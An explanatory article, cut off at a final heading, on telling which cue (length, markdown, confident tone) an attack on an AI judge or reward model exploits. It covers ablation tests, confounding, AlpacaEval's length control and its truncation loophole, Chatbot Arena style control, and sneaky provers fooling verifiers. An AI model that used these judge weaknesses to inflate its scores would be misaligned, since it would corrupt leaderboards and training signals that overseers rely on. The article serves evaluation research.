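# How to test which flaw an attack on an AI judge exploits: removing or holding fixed the suspected cue

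## What does it mean to say that an attack exploits a particular flaw?

People who build language models collect far more answers than anyone can read, so they leave much of the grading to a judge, which scores an answer or picks the better of two. The judge is usually a language model instructed to grade. It can also be a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, whose scores then steer the training of another model), a verifier trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones, or a human voter on a public website. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) write the judge as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns a number from 1 to 10. Leaderboards rank models by such scores, and training pushes models towards whatever earns high ones, so a weakness in the judge harms both the rankings and the training.

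An attack is a change to an answer, or a kind of answer, that raises the judge's score without a matching gain in quality. It doesn't have to be intentional, since a model in training can produce one by chance.

Suppose a judge scores answers out of 9. It gives the plain version of an answer 5 and the attacked version 7, though a careful expert would call the two equally good. The same thing happens on several hundred questions, so luck doesn't explain it. The 2-point difference is the gain. The attacked versions are longer, have more headings and sound more confident. Each of these is a cue, a feature of the answer or its presentation that may sway the judge. The judge has a flaw if it tends to reward a cue, or a combination of cues, beyond what quality warrants.

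That last condition matters, because headings do help some readers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five language models pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown (text with headings, lists and bold type) and one in plain prose. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means choosing markdown every time, four of the judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Soumik also showed 30 of the pairs to two human annotators, who chose markdown 57% of the time on average, against 73% to 97% for those four judges. This is the right comparison to make, because the markdown versions may simply have been easier to read, and the flaw is only the preference beyond what the layout deserves. However, two people and 30 pairs are thin evidence.

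### Long answers win, so the judge rewards length?

In the invented case, the winning answers are long and the losing ones are short, which is the difference most people will notice first. The winning answers also have headings and a confident tone. A judge that ignored length and gave two points for headings would produce exactly the same scores, and so would one that gave two points for confidence. Collecting a thousand more answers of the same kind wouldn't show which cue the judge rewards, because the three cues would still appear together.

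A real judge can favour markdown without favouring length. Soumik also tested pairs in which one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without improving it. Llama 3.3-70B favoured the longer answer (+0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4, if anything, leaned towards the shorter (−0.12). Yet Claude Sonnet 4 had a markdown preference of 0.68. If long answers full of headings beat short plain ones under that judge, it would be a mistake to attribute the wins to length.

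*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for measuring what reward models respond to, makes the point more generally. Suppose the very negative answers in a dataset also contain more typos and sloppier formatting. Comparing the average reward of positive and negative answers will then measure the effects of typos and formatting along with sentiment. The comparison can show a large apparent effect of sentiment even when the reward model does not respond to sentiment at all.

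A lack of correlation can also mislead. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar of one-line reviews, each with a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. If favourable and unfavourable reviews both use negation exactly half the time, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts by itself whether a review is favourable. Yet changing either one turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, or the reverse. So an attack may exploit a cue that shows no correlation with the score across a set of answers.

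### The claim is about an answer nobody has written yet

"This attack exploits length" is a counterfactual claim about the score this judge would have given if the attacked answer had kept its headings, confident tone and substance but had the length of the original answer. Suppose the attack raised the score from 5 to 7. If the shorter version would still have scored 7, length contributed nothing to the gain. If it would have scored 5, the whole gain depended on length.

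J(length, headings, confidence) is the judge's score with the substance held fixed, where 1 is a cue's attacked value and 0 is its plain value. The gain is J(1,1,1) − J(0,0,0), which is 7 − 5 = 2. The part that depends on length is J(1,1,1) − J(0,1,1), and the original experiment never measured the second term. Reber and colleagues define the average effect of an attribute in the same way, as E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))], where R is the reward, X is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of one response that differ only in the attribute. The naive comparison, E[R | attribute present] − E[R | attribute absent], averages over different responses, which may also differ in other ways.

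In medicine, half the data for such a comparison is always missing, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. An automated judge can score both versions of a response as often as one likes, but the second version is hard to write. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a response of length 100, for which it is very hard to write a version of length 50 that is otherwise the same. Cutting words usually cuts information, and according to an analysis cited in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), longer responses win mainly because they contain more of it. A test that shortens an answer by dropping half its content therefore changes both the length and the amount of information, and the judge ought to reward information.

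The judge's written reasons cannot replace the missing score. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal (2026) uses "rationalization bias" for verdicts and explanations that follow the cues rather than the evidence in the text. Tapwal tests for it by changing the cues while keeping the texts the same.

### Confounders and mediators

Suppose now that nobody edited the answers. Model A wrote the short plain ones and model B wrote the long ones, and longer answers score higher in the judge's records. Model B also uses headings, and this particular judge rewards only headings. The writer is then a confounder, a factor that influences both the cue (length) and the verdict (through the headings), so that the two are correlated without one causing the other. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives the textbook example of smoking, which causes both yellow fingers and cancer. Scrubbing smokers' hands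 would not change cancer rates, and trimming model B's answers while keeping the headings would likewise not change their scores.

Length plays a different role when the question is why model B beats model A, rather than whether length affects the score. If the judge does reward length in this case, part of B's advantage arises because B writes longer answers and the judge scores them higher. Length is then a mediator, a factor through which part of a cause's effect passes.

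The terms "mediator" and "confounder" are often mixed up. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), a correction to an automatic leaderboard, estimates what the judge's preference would be if a model's outputs were as long as the baseline's. It models length as an undesirable mediator between the model and the verdict, but also calls it a confounder. As *The Confounder-Mediator Dilemma* explains, an estimate of a cause's total effect should adjust for confounders but not for mediators, because adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it. The leaderboard correction is meant to remove that part, but an analyst who wants to know a model's total gain, by whatever route, should keep it.

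Confounding in the data a judge learns from can also give the judge a real flaw. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden factor, user engagement, drives both the quality and the length of responses, while human preference depends on quality alone. A reward model fitted in the standard way still gives weight to length, so an adversary can raise the reward by padding an answer without changing its content.

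### Necessary for the gain, or sufficient for it?

Taking the extra length out of an attacked answer and adding length to a plain one may sound like one experiment run in two directions. They answer different questions. Removal tests whether the cue is necessary for the gain, and adding it alone tests whether the cue is sufficient. Here are four imaginary judges, all of which fit the original observation of 5 and 7:

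| What the judge rewards | Plain answer | Attacked answer | Attacked answer, extra length removed | Plain answer, length added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Headings | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Length or headings (either is enough, both add nothing more) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Length and headings, only together | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who ran only the removal test would conclude that length isn't the flaw in the third row, even though length alone is enough to fool that judge. In the fourth row, they would conclude that length is the flaw, even though padding a plain answer doesn't raise its score. Running both tests distinguishes all four judges but leaves other questions open. For example, a judge that rewards only a confident tone would produce the same results as one that rewards only headings. Real scores are also less clear-cut. If removing the extra length lowers a score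 from 7 to 6, length accounts for part of the gain.

The gap between the two questions shows up outside invented tables. Reber and colleagues find that the average effect of an attribute among responses that have it can differ substantially from the effect among responses that lack it. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) measures the two separately for six classifiers of hateful or abusive text. In five of the six, the word "Muslims" had high sufficiency, meaning that its mere presence tended to trigger the label even in a neutral text, while "women" scored much lower. (Causal theory has formal probabilities of necessity and sufficiency as well; the plain senses are enough for reading the table.)

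Four designs can supply the missing scores. Cue ablation removes the suspected cue from the attacked answer and scores it again, which tests whether the cue is necessary. Adding only the cue to a clean answer tests whether it is sufficient. Xu and colleagues did this with several cues, including a note that most reviewers had liked the response, and left the body of the answer unchanged. Statistical control uses existing comparisons to estimate the result if the cue were equal on both sides, which is useful when nobody can rewrite the answers. A placebo edit makes a change of the same kind and size as the ablation but leaves the cue in place. If the score drops after both edits, that suggests the editing caused the drop rather than the loss of the cue. Xu and colleagues ran a similar check inside the judge and found that shifting its internal activations along a direction associated with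 a bias moved the scores about ten times as much as random shifts of the same size.

### Why the diagnosis matters

A wrong diagnosis can shift some places in a leaderboard ranking, but it does more harm in training, where the attacker keeps adapting. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up a contest between a trusted verifier, which tries to give the correct answer to a problem, and a more powerful but untrusted prover, which tries to persuade the verifier of a particular answer whether or not it is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this game to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role.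 Each round begins by training a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers. In effect, the sneaky prover supplies attacks and the retraining serves as the repair.

Suppose one round leaves a hundred wrong solutions with high scores. Some are long, some are full of headings, some are terse, and they concern different problems. A team that sorts them by appearance might write a repair for each group. But if all hundred scored well because the verifier gives credit for a confident tone, none of those repairs fixes the flaw, and the next prover only has to sound confident in some other layout. With the correct diagnosis, the team could have dealt with all hundred by repairing that one flaw. Whether real attacks share flaws this neatly has to be tested, because it can't be determined from their appearance.

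Kirchner and colleagues may have seen a verifier learn from the wrong cue. They tried an alternative scheme that rewarded the prover for being convincing only when the solution's correctness matched its role. If the verifier grows more robust, the sneaky prover should need more training steps to succeed in each new round, but under this scheme the number of steps did not rise consistently. They hypothesize that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly settled into distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning much about correctness. They also say that poor tuning or too few rounds could explain the result.

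A repair can also act on the intended cue and still leave the judge biased. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics with three answers per question: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a wordy correct one (477). An older model favoured the wordy correct answers. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove the preference for longer answers, penalised wordiness so heavily that they preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones. For more entangled biases, Fein and colleagues expect that correcting one feature will redirect the bias rather than remove it, because the spurious features correlate with quality and with each other.

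A patch that stops one attack can still leave the judge open to others. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary attacked scoring rubrics again after their first repair and found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. The count doesn't distinguish exploits of new flaws from new ways of exploiting the old one.

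## How do length-controlled win rates work, and what do they show?

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions, meant to represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. For each instruction, the model under test writes one answer and a fixed baseline model writes another. A judge compares the two and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. In the standard version, GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) is both the baseline and the judge. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 30% against another, the other scores 70%.

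AlpacaEval's makers randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because the people whose judgements they had analysed also preferred longer answers. That was reasonable while the benchmark was used only to develop one model. Dubois and colleagues explain that once it became a public leaderboard, model developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on human readers.

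The length-controlled version, from 2024, uses a statistical control to estimate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. This quantity is a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of a cause on an outcome when a mediator is held at a chosen value. Here the cause is the choice of model, the outcome is the verdict, and the mediator is the difference in length, which is held at zero.

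### The regression

The method fits a logistic regression to verdicts the judge has already given:

P(tested model wins) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The function logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability, and zero into 50%. The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general strength of the tested model m relative to the baseline b. In the length term, d is how much longer the tested model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly the tested model's wins are associated with length. In the instruction term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and the two ψ coefficients let difficulty affect the two models differently. Including difficulty makes the other estimates more precise, because a baseline may be much better at, say, coding than at other tasks.

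Dividing by s expresses the difference in standard deviations instead of characters. The formula doesn't subtract the average difference, so zero still means equal length. The tanh function then maps the result to between −1 and 1. It is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens farther out, which fits the expectation that the first extra paragraph sways a judge more than the tenth. It also changes sign when the two models swap places, so their win rates still add up to 100%.

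Suppose the model term is −0.2, φ is 0.9, the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and there is no instruction term. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, length contributes 0.69, the sum is 0.49, and the predicted win rate is 61.9%. At equal length, only the −0.2 remains and the predicted win rate falls to 45.0%, so the model would lose to the baseline. If the answer were three standard deviations longer, the predicted win rate would rise only to 66.7%, compared with 92.4% without the tanh.

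The published score does the same for all 805 instructions. It is the average of logistic((θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x), which omits the length term. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties γ_x once, from all the models together, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change any other model's score.

The weak point is φ, which the regression estimates by checking whether a model wins more often on the instructions where its answer is longer relative to the baseline's. On those instructions, the answer may also have more headings or more facts, or the model may have known more about the subject. φ partly captures anything that varies with length, and setting the length term to zero removes everything φ has captured. The resulting change is the effect of length alone only if nothing else influences both length and verdict once the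 regression has accounted for the model and the instruction, which is a strong assumption for text.

### How short answers can fool the control

Dubois and colleagues shortened most of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, but left intact the good answers that were about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, which was appropriately low because most of the answers were useless. The simplest version of the length control raised it to 25.9%.

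In an invented example, 90 of 100 answers are a few characters long and all lose. The other 10 are as long as the baseline's, and 8 of them win, so the raw win rate is 8%. Because the very short answers always lose, the regression can fit those 90 losses almost perfectly by giving φ a large value. Its prediction for equal length then rests only on the 10 intact answers, and the length-controlled win rate comes out near 80%. The data don't show how the other 90 would have done at full length, and the 10 are a bad guide because they were left intact for being good.

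The remedy is regularisation with a small penalty on large values of φ. The regression then attributes poor results to the model term first, and the length term accounts only for what is left. The penalty lowered the manipulated score from 25.9% to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw rate, and had no perceptible effect on ordinary models.

A milder form of the problem could arise without any attack. If a model gives one-line replies to questions it can't answer, its shortest replies will also be its worst, regardless of any preference the judge has for length. The regression would then attribute to length some of the losses caused by the model's lack of knowledge, and the length-controlled win rate would be too high.

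### What the 2024 tests found

Dubois and colleagues first tested whether a model could change its score just by being told to write more or less. They prompted six models to be as concise as possible, or to give as much detail as possible, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed (%) | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
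| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 |

Length control reduced the variation between prompts from about 25% of the average score to 10%, but the effect differed by model. In percentage points, the range shrank greatly for the baseline and Mixtral, shrank only slightly for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and grew a little for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. Relative to its score, GPT-3.5 Turbo's variation still fell, because length control roughly doubled its win rates, but Alpaca 7B's rose slightly.

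Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), however, treats it as evidence that people can still manipulate the score, because one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. The paper argues that many questions have no well-defined expected length, and proposes stating the desired length in the instruction.

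The second test compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after length control. A bootstrap test, which resamples the data to see how much the difference could vary by chance, gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correlation also had little room to improve from 0.94.

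Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, repeated the comparison with the same GPT-4 Turbo judge. Correcting for length raised the correlation with the Arena's February 2024 ranking from 0.927 to 0.975, much as before. The correlation with the August 2024 ranking, which covered more models, rose only from 0.944 to 0.953, but it rose from 0.917 to 0.969 when that ranking was also adjusted for length. This is probably because Arena voters favour long answers too, so the improvement in agreement is clearest when the length preference is removed from both the judge's verdicts and the votes. The Arena is therefore an awkward standard for deciding whether a length correction is right.

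The control also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, an open model averaging 2,521 characters, fell from 33.2% to 29.7% and lost 8 places. These shifts are consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias, as Dubois and colleagues say, but the correction would raise models with short answers and lower those with long ones whenever φ is positive, whether or not anyone had trained for length.

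### Other ways to adjust for length

Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with two simpler corrections that others had proposed. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for comparisons where the tested model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for comparisons where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length.

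| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Balancing does so badly under truncation because both groups get equal weight, however small they are. If the 10 intact answers in the invented case were all slightly longer than the baseline's, the balanced win rate would be the average of 0% and 80%, which is 40%. Even without an attack, a model that almost always writes more than the baseline will have very few answers in the shorter group, so half its score will depend on those few verdicts.

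Normalising is very simple and held up best under truncation, but the result no longer behaves like a win rate, because two models' scores against each other needn't add up to 100%. Dubois and colleagues chose the regression partly for this reason and partly because it estimates a defined causal quantity. Those are good reasons, although leaderboard designers worried mainly about truncation might have chosen differently.

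Which model wins can depend on the length adjustment used. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran AlpacaEval's instructions with three newer judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and checked several rankings with two length adjustments. One was a logistic regression evaluated at zero length difference. The other kept only the prompts where the model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, so it compared answers that were actually similar in length but discarded the rest of the data.

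All three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-Next-80B also wrote longer answers, but the judges still preferred it under both length adjustments, which counts against length as the explanation. All three judges also ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5 on raw win rate. Opus's answers were about 43% shorter (1,471 characters against 2,577), and after adjustment the order depended on the judge and the method. For example, Gemini and Sonnet preferred Opus on the prompts with matched lengths. When comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smaller Flash-Lite, Haiku preferred Flash-Lite on the matched prompts but Flash under the regression, by 0.863 to 0.854.

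When two adjustments disagree like this, we can't tell from the data whether length decided the ranking. Neither adjustment can show whether length made a particular attacked answer win, either. As Ayyagari points out, the length-controlled win rate changes the aggregate but leaves each individual verdict as it was.

### Should a judge ignore length at all?

An objection to controlling for length is that longer answers are often better. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Findings of EMNLP 2025), Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split an answer's quality into desirability and information mass, and propose that quality increases with their sum. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity and other properties that don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy (roughly, how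 unpredictable the text is given the question), and it tends to grow with length.

Their experiments separate length from information better than the regression can. They repeated GPT-4's answers three times, which tripled the length and added no information. The repeated answers won less than 50% of the time against the originals. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. But when they prompted GPT-4 for detailed answers, without asking for anything undesirable, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones beat the concise ones. Length alone doesn't seem to raise an answer's win rate, at least when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge.

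That doesn't prove the judge is right to reward the extra information. Hu and colleagues define quality as the annotator's own assessment, so a judge that overvalues detail would produce the same pattern. The human votes are better evidence. The table shows win rates for three kinds of GPT-4 answer, where "Quality Enhancement" is a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers:

| Kind of answer | Humans, usual baseline (%) | Judge, raw (%) | Judge, length-controlled (%) | Humans, baseline of similar length (%) |
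|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

With the usual baseline, the raw win rate is always within about 5 points of the human one, while the length-controlled rate differs from it by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, because people's preferences also depend on length. They propose AdapAlpaca, in which the baseline model writes reference answers in five length ranges, the shortest under 200 words and the longest 800 to 1,000. Each answer is then compared with a reference from its own range. With this method, the judge's win rate was within about 1 point of the human one.

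The numbers don't fully support this conclusion. The length-controlled rate estimates how answers of equal length would compare, so it shouldn't be judged against votes on answers of unequal length. The right comparison is with the last column, which reduces the errors to about 6, 2 and 10 points. The control still does poorly on the Quality Enhancement answers, rating them no better than the baseline's even though people preferred them at similar length. Perhaps the answers that the prompt lengthened most were also the ones it improved most, and φ absorbed the improvement. Three kinds of answer from one model are too few to tell. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that AdapAlpaca has a problem too, since changing a reference answer's length may also change its quality.

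Another version of the objection is that the right length depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Findings of NAACL, 2025), Bu, Huo and colleagues contrast two requests. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. They trained reward models on human comparisons of answers. An ordinary reward model agreed with the human choice 62.2% of the time. Two existing methods that suppress the preference for length on every question reduced this to 59.1% and 57.9%. The failure rate rose from 19% to about 45% on questions where length mattered to the askers, and fell from 64% to under 40% on the others.

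Those failure rates overstate the effect. Bu and colleagues sorted the data by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, and that sorting alone makes a model that stops favouring length likely to get worse on one group and better on the other. The fall in overall accuracy is stronger evidence. Their own model, which learns from the question how much weight to give length, reached 63.2%, about 1 point above the ordinary model. These experiments are about training reward models, not AlpacaEval's regression, but the regression also doesn't account for what the asker wanted, because it has one length coefficient per model and sets the length difference to zero on every instruction.

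Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation the "simplifying assumption" that one wants to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long. They defend the correction on practical grounds. People read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, and a score that can move from 22.9% to 64.3% with one line in the prompt depends too much on the prompt. The corrected ranking also agreed better with the Arena's human votes, even though those votes had no length correction. Huang and colleagues, who correct reward models for length by a different method, add a constant that sets how much of the length effect to subtract. The evaluator has to choose this constant, but can use it to keep some of the effect where length is useful.

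The two sides are partly answering different questions. A measure of which answers people would rather receive should include the value of a fuller explanation. Length control makes more sense for measuring how much of a win depends on length and whatever comes with it. Even then, if an attack loses its advantage under length control, the judge may have been biased toward length or may have rightly valued the extra detail.

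### How people use it in 2025 and 2026

Papers on preference tuning (training a model on pairs of better and worse answers) now routinely report both raw and length-controlled win rates, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) does. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a model's drop under length control measures how much its score depended on length rather than quality. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares a new tuning method with a standard one in 16 configurations. In 14 of them, the length-controlled rate minus the raw rate was higher for the new method, which the paper takes as a sign that it exploits length less.

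That reading needs care, because with a positive φ, any model that writes less than the baseline will usually score higher after length control, even one that has never been tuned. In *AdaDPO*, 31 of the 32 runs had a length-controlled rate at least as high as the raw one, including runs with the standard method. The gap between the two rates mostly reflects how long a model's answers are compared with GPT-4 Turbo's and how strongly its wins correlate with length. The gap is more informative alongside average lengths, which *AdaDPO* also reports. The new method's answers were shorter in 12 of the 16 configurations.

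*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored poorly on the length-controlled benchmark. The paper says the length correction is the likely cause, because the model's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a comparison model. This is plausible, but the difference in average length doesn't by itself show how much the correction lowered the score.

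Researchers have also applied the control to other tasks. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the regression to judge personalised answers. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses it for translations. According to that paper, the regression needs about 400 items per comparison, so only raw win rates are given for each direction of translation. The paper's corrected and raw rates agree within 1 to 2 points, which isn't surprising when the source text largely fixes the length. Arena-Hard v2, another benchmark with a language model as judge, has a built-in length adjustment. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports Arena-Hard v2 scores with and without the adjustment, using the same answers and verdicts. On hard prompts, the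 paper's method for controlling length in training scored 17.3 after adjustment, against 16.6 for a model that writes much longer answers, and the uncertainty intervals overlap.

The original judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, is being retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives two shutdown dates for it, 26 March 2026 in one list and 23 October 2026 in another. OpenAI also plans to shut down two obvious replacements, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027. EvalScope's *alpaca eval*, the documentation for a toolkit that runs the benchmark, still lists the old model as the default judge. It also says the toolkit doesn't support length-controlled win rates, so the toolkit's scores are raw win rates.

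Changing the judge will probably affect the scores more than the ranking. Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on five models and got the same order each time, but Mistral Large scored 32.7%, 28.2% or 45.5% depending on the judge. Ayyagari's three judges also ranked ten newer models similarly on raw win rate, with Kendall's τ (a measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 is perfect) between 0.87 and 0.96. The length control has to be refitted for each new judge, because its coefficients describe how one judge's verdicts varied with length. For the same reason, an old correction is weak evidence of whether the new judge has the same flaw.

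## What does style control in Chatbot Arena add, and is it causal?

AlpacaEval's length control corrects a language model's verdicts for one cue. Chatbot Arena uses a similar regression to correct its visitors' votes for several cues at once. The site, now called Arena, reveals the names of the two competing models only after the vote, and votes cast after that don't count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena also discards conversations in which someone tries to get a model to identify itself, for example by asking its name. These account for less than 4% of all votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. These rules keep brand names from swaying voters, who still see everything else about the answers, including their length and layout.

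The ranking comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning wins and losses into ratings. Each language model gets a strength, β, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A's strength is 0.5 higher than model B's, A should win 62% of the time. The method can also rank models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1.

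Anything that regularly helps a model win raises its β. If voters like bold type, a model that uses a lot of it gets a higher β, just as it would for getting more facts right.

### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024, LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, tried to separate style from substance. Its post *Does style matter?* adds four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists.

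P(A beats B) = logistic( (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

z = normalise( (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B) )

Here f_A and f_B are the amounts of a feature in the two answers, and γ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The outer normalisation puts the four features on a common scale so their coefficients can be compared. The style-controlled score uses only β and estimates how the model would do if both answers had the same length and the same amount of markdown.

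Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 before normalisation, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. This is sensible for length but has an odd effect on counts of features such as headers. If one answer has no headers, the ratio is 1 whether the other has one header or twenty, so the control adjusts for both cases equally.

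The Arena fits one coefficient per feature for all models and voters, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model. Since β already accounts for each model's average success, the γ coefficients depend on variation from battle to battle, such as whether models win more often when their answers are longer than usual relative to the opponent's. The control then extrapolates from those coefficients to correct for lasting style differences between models.

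Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a similar regression to about 137,000 French-language votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. When the regression included all their style features but not model strengths, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold type was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning. Adding model strengths reduced this to 11.0%. Much of the apparent reward for bold type therefore came from differences between the models that use it and the models that don't.

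### Lists get the credit for length

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with different controls:

| Controls | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

With only markdown in the regression, lists look important. Each unit of the list feature raises the odds of winning by about 12%. Once length is in the regression too, the figure is 3%. This is omitted-variable bias: when a regression leaves out a factor that affects the outcome, the coefficients of whatever goes along with that factor absorb some of its effect. Approximately,

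list coefficient without length ≈ γ_lists + γ_length × δ

where δ is how much longer answers tend to be for each extra unit of lists, with the models and the other markdown features held fixed. (The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression.) Putting in the numbers gives 0.111 ≈ 0.031 + 0.249 × δ, so δ is about 0.32. LMSYS doesn't report δ, but it would be no surprise if answers with more lists were also somewhat longer.

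The bias is much smaller in the other direction. Leaving out markdown raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267, because the three markdown coefficients are too small to add much to it.

Someone who suspected lists and controlled only for markdown would therefore have found a clear effect, but adding length would have removed nearly three quarters of it. The length coefficient of 0.249 may likewise include some of the effect of completeness and correctness, which the regression doesn't control for.

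The French votes follow the same pattern. Lists were associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning when Zilinskas and colleagues tested them alone, 6.6% when they included the other formatting features, and 1.7% (no longer statistically significant) when they also added length and measures of language such as vocabulary variety. The association for bold type shrank proportionally less, from 27.0% to 19.0% and then 11.0%. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading even the estimates from the regression with all the formatting features as each feature's own contribution, because features that usually appear together are hard to separate.

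The choice of controls also changes the Arena's ranking. These are overall ranks from August 2024, in which models with similar scores can share a place:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini falls nine places, to 15th, whether the regression controls for length or for markdown. An analyst who ran only one of these regressions would have blamed whichever cue it controlled for. With both controls the model falls twelve places, to 18th, rather than the eighteen places that two separate effects would suggest, so the two controls are probably removing much of the same advantage. This inference is rough, because one place in the ranking doesn't always correspond to the same difference in score.

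Claude 3 Opus rises further when only markdown is controlled than when both markdown and length are. This is probably another result of the inflated markdown coefficients. If Opus uses little markdown, the markdown-only regression raises its score too much, and adding length reverses part of that increase.

### Is length a mediator or a confounder?

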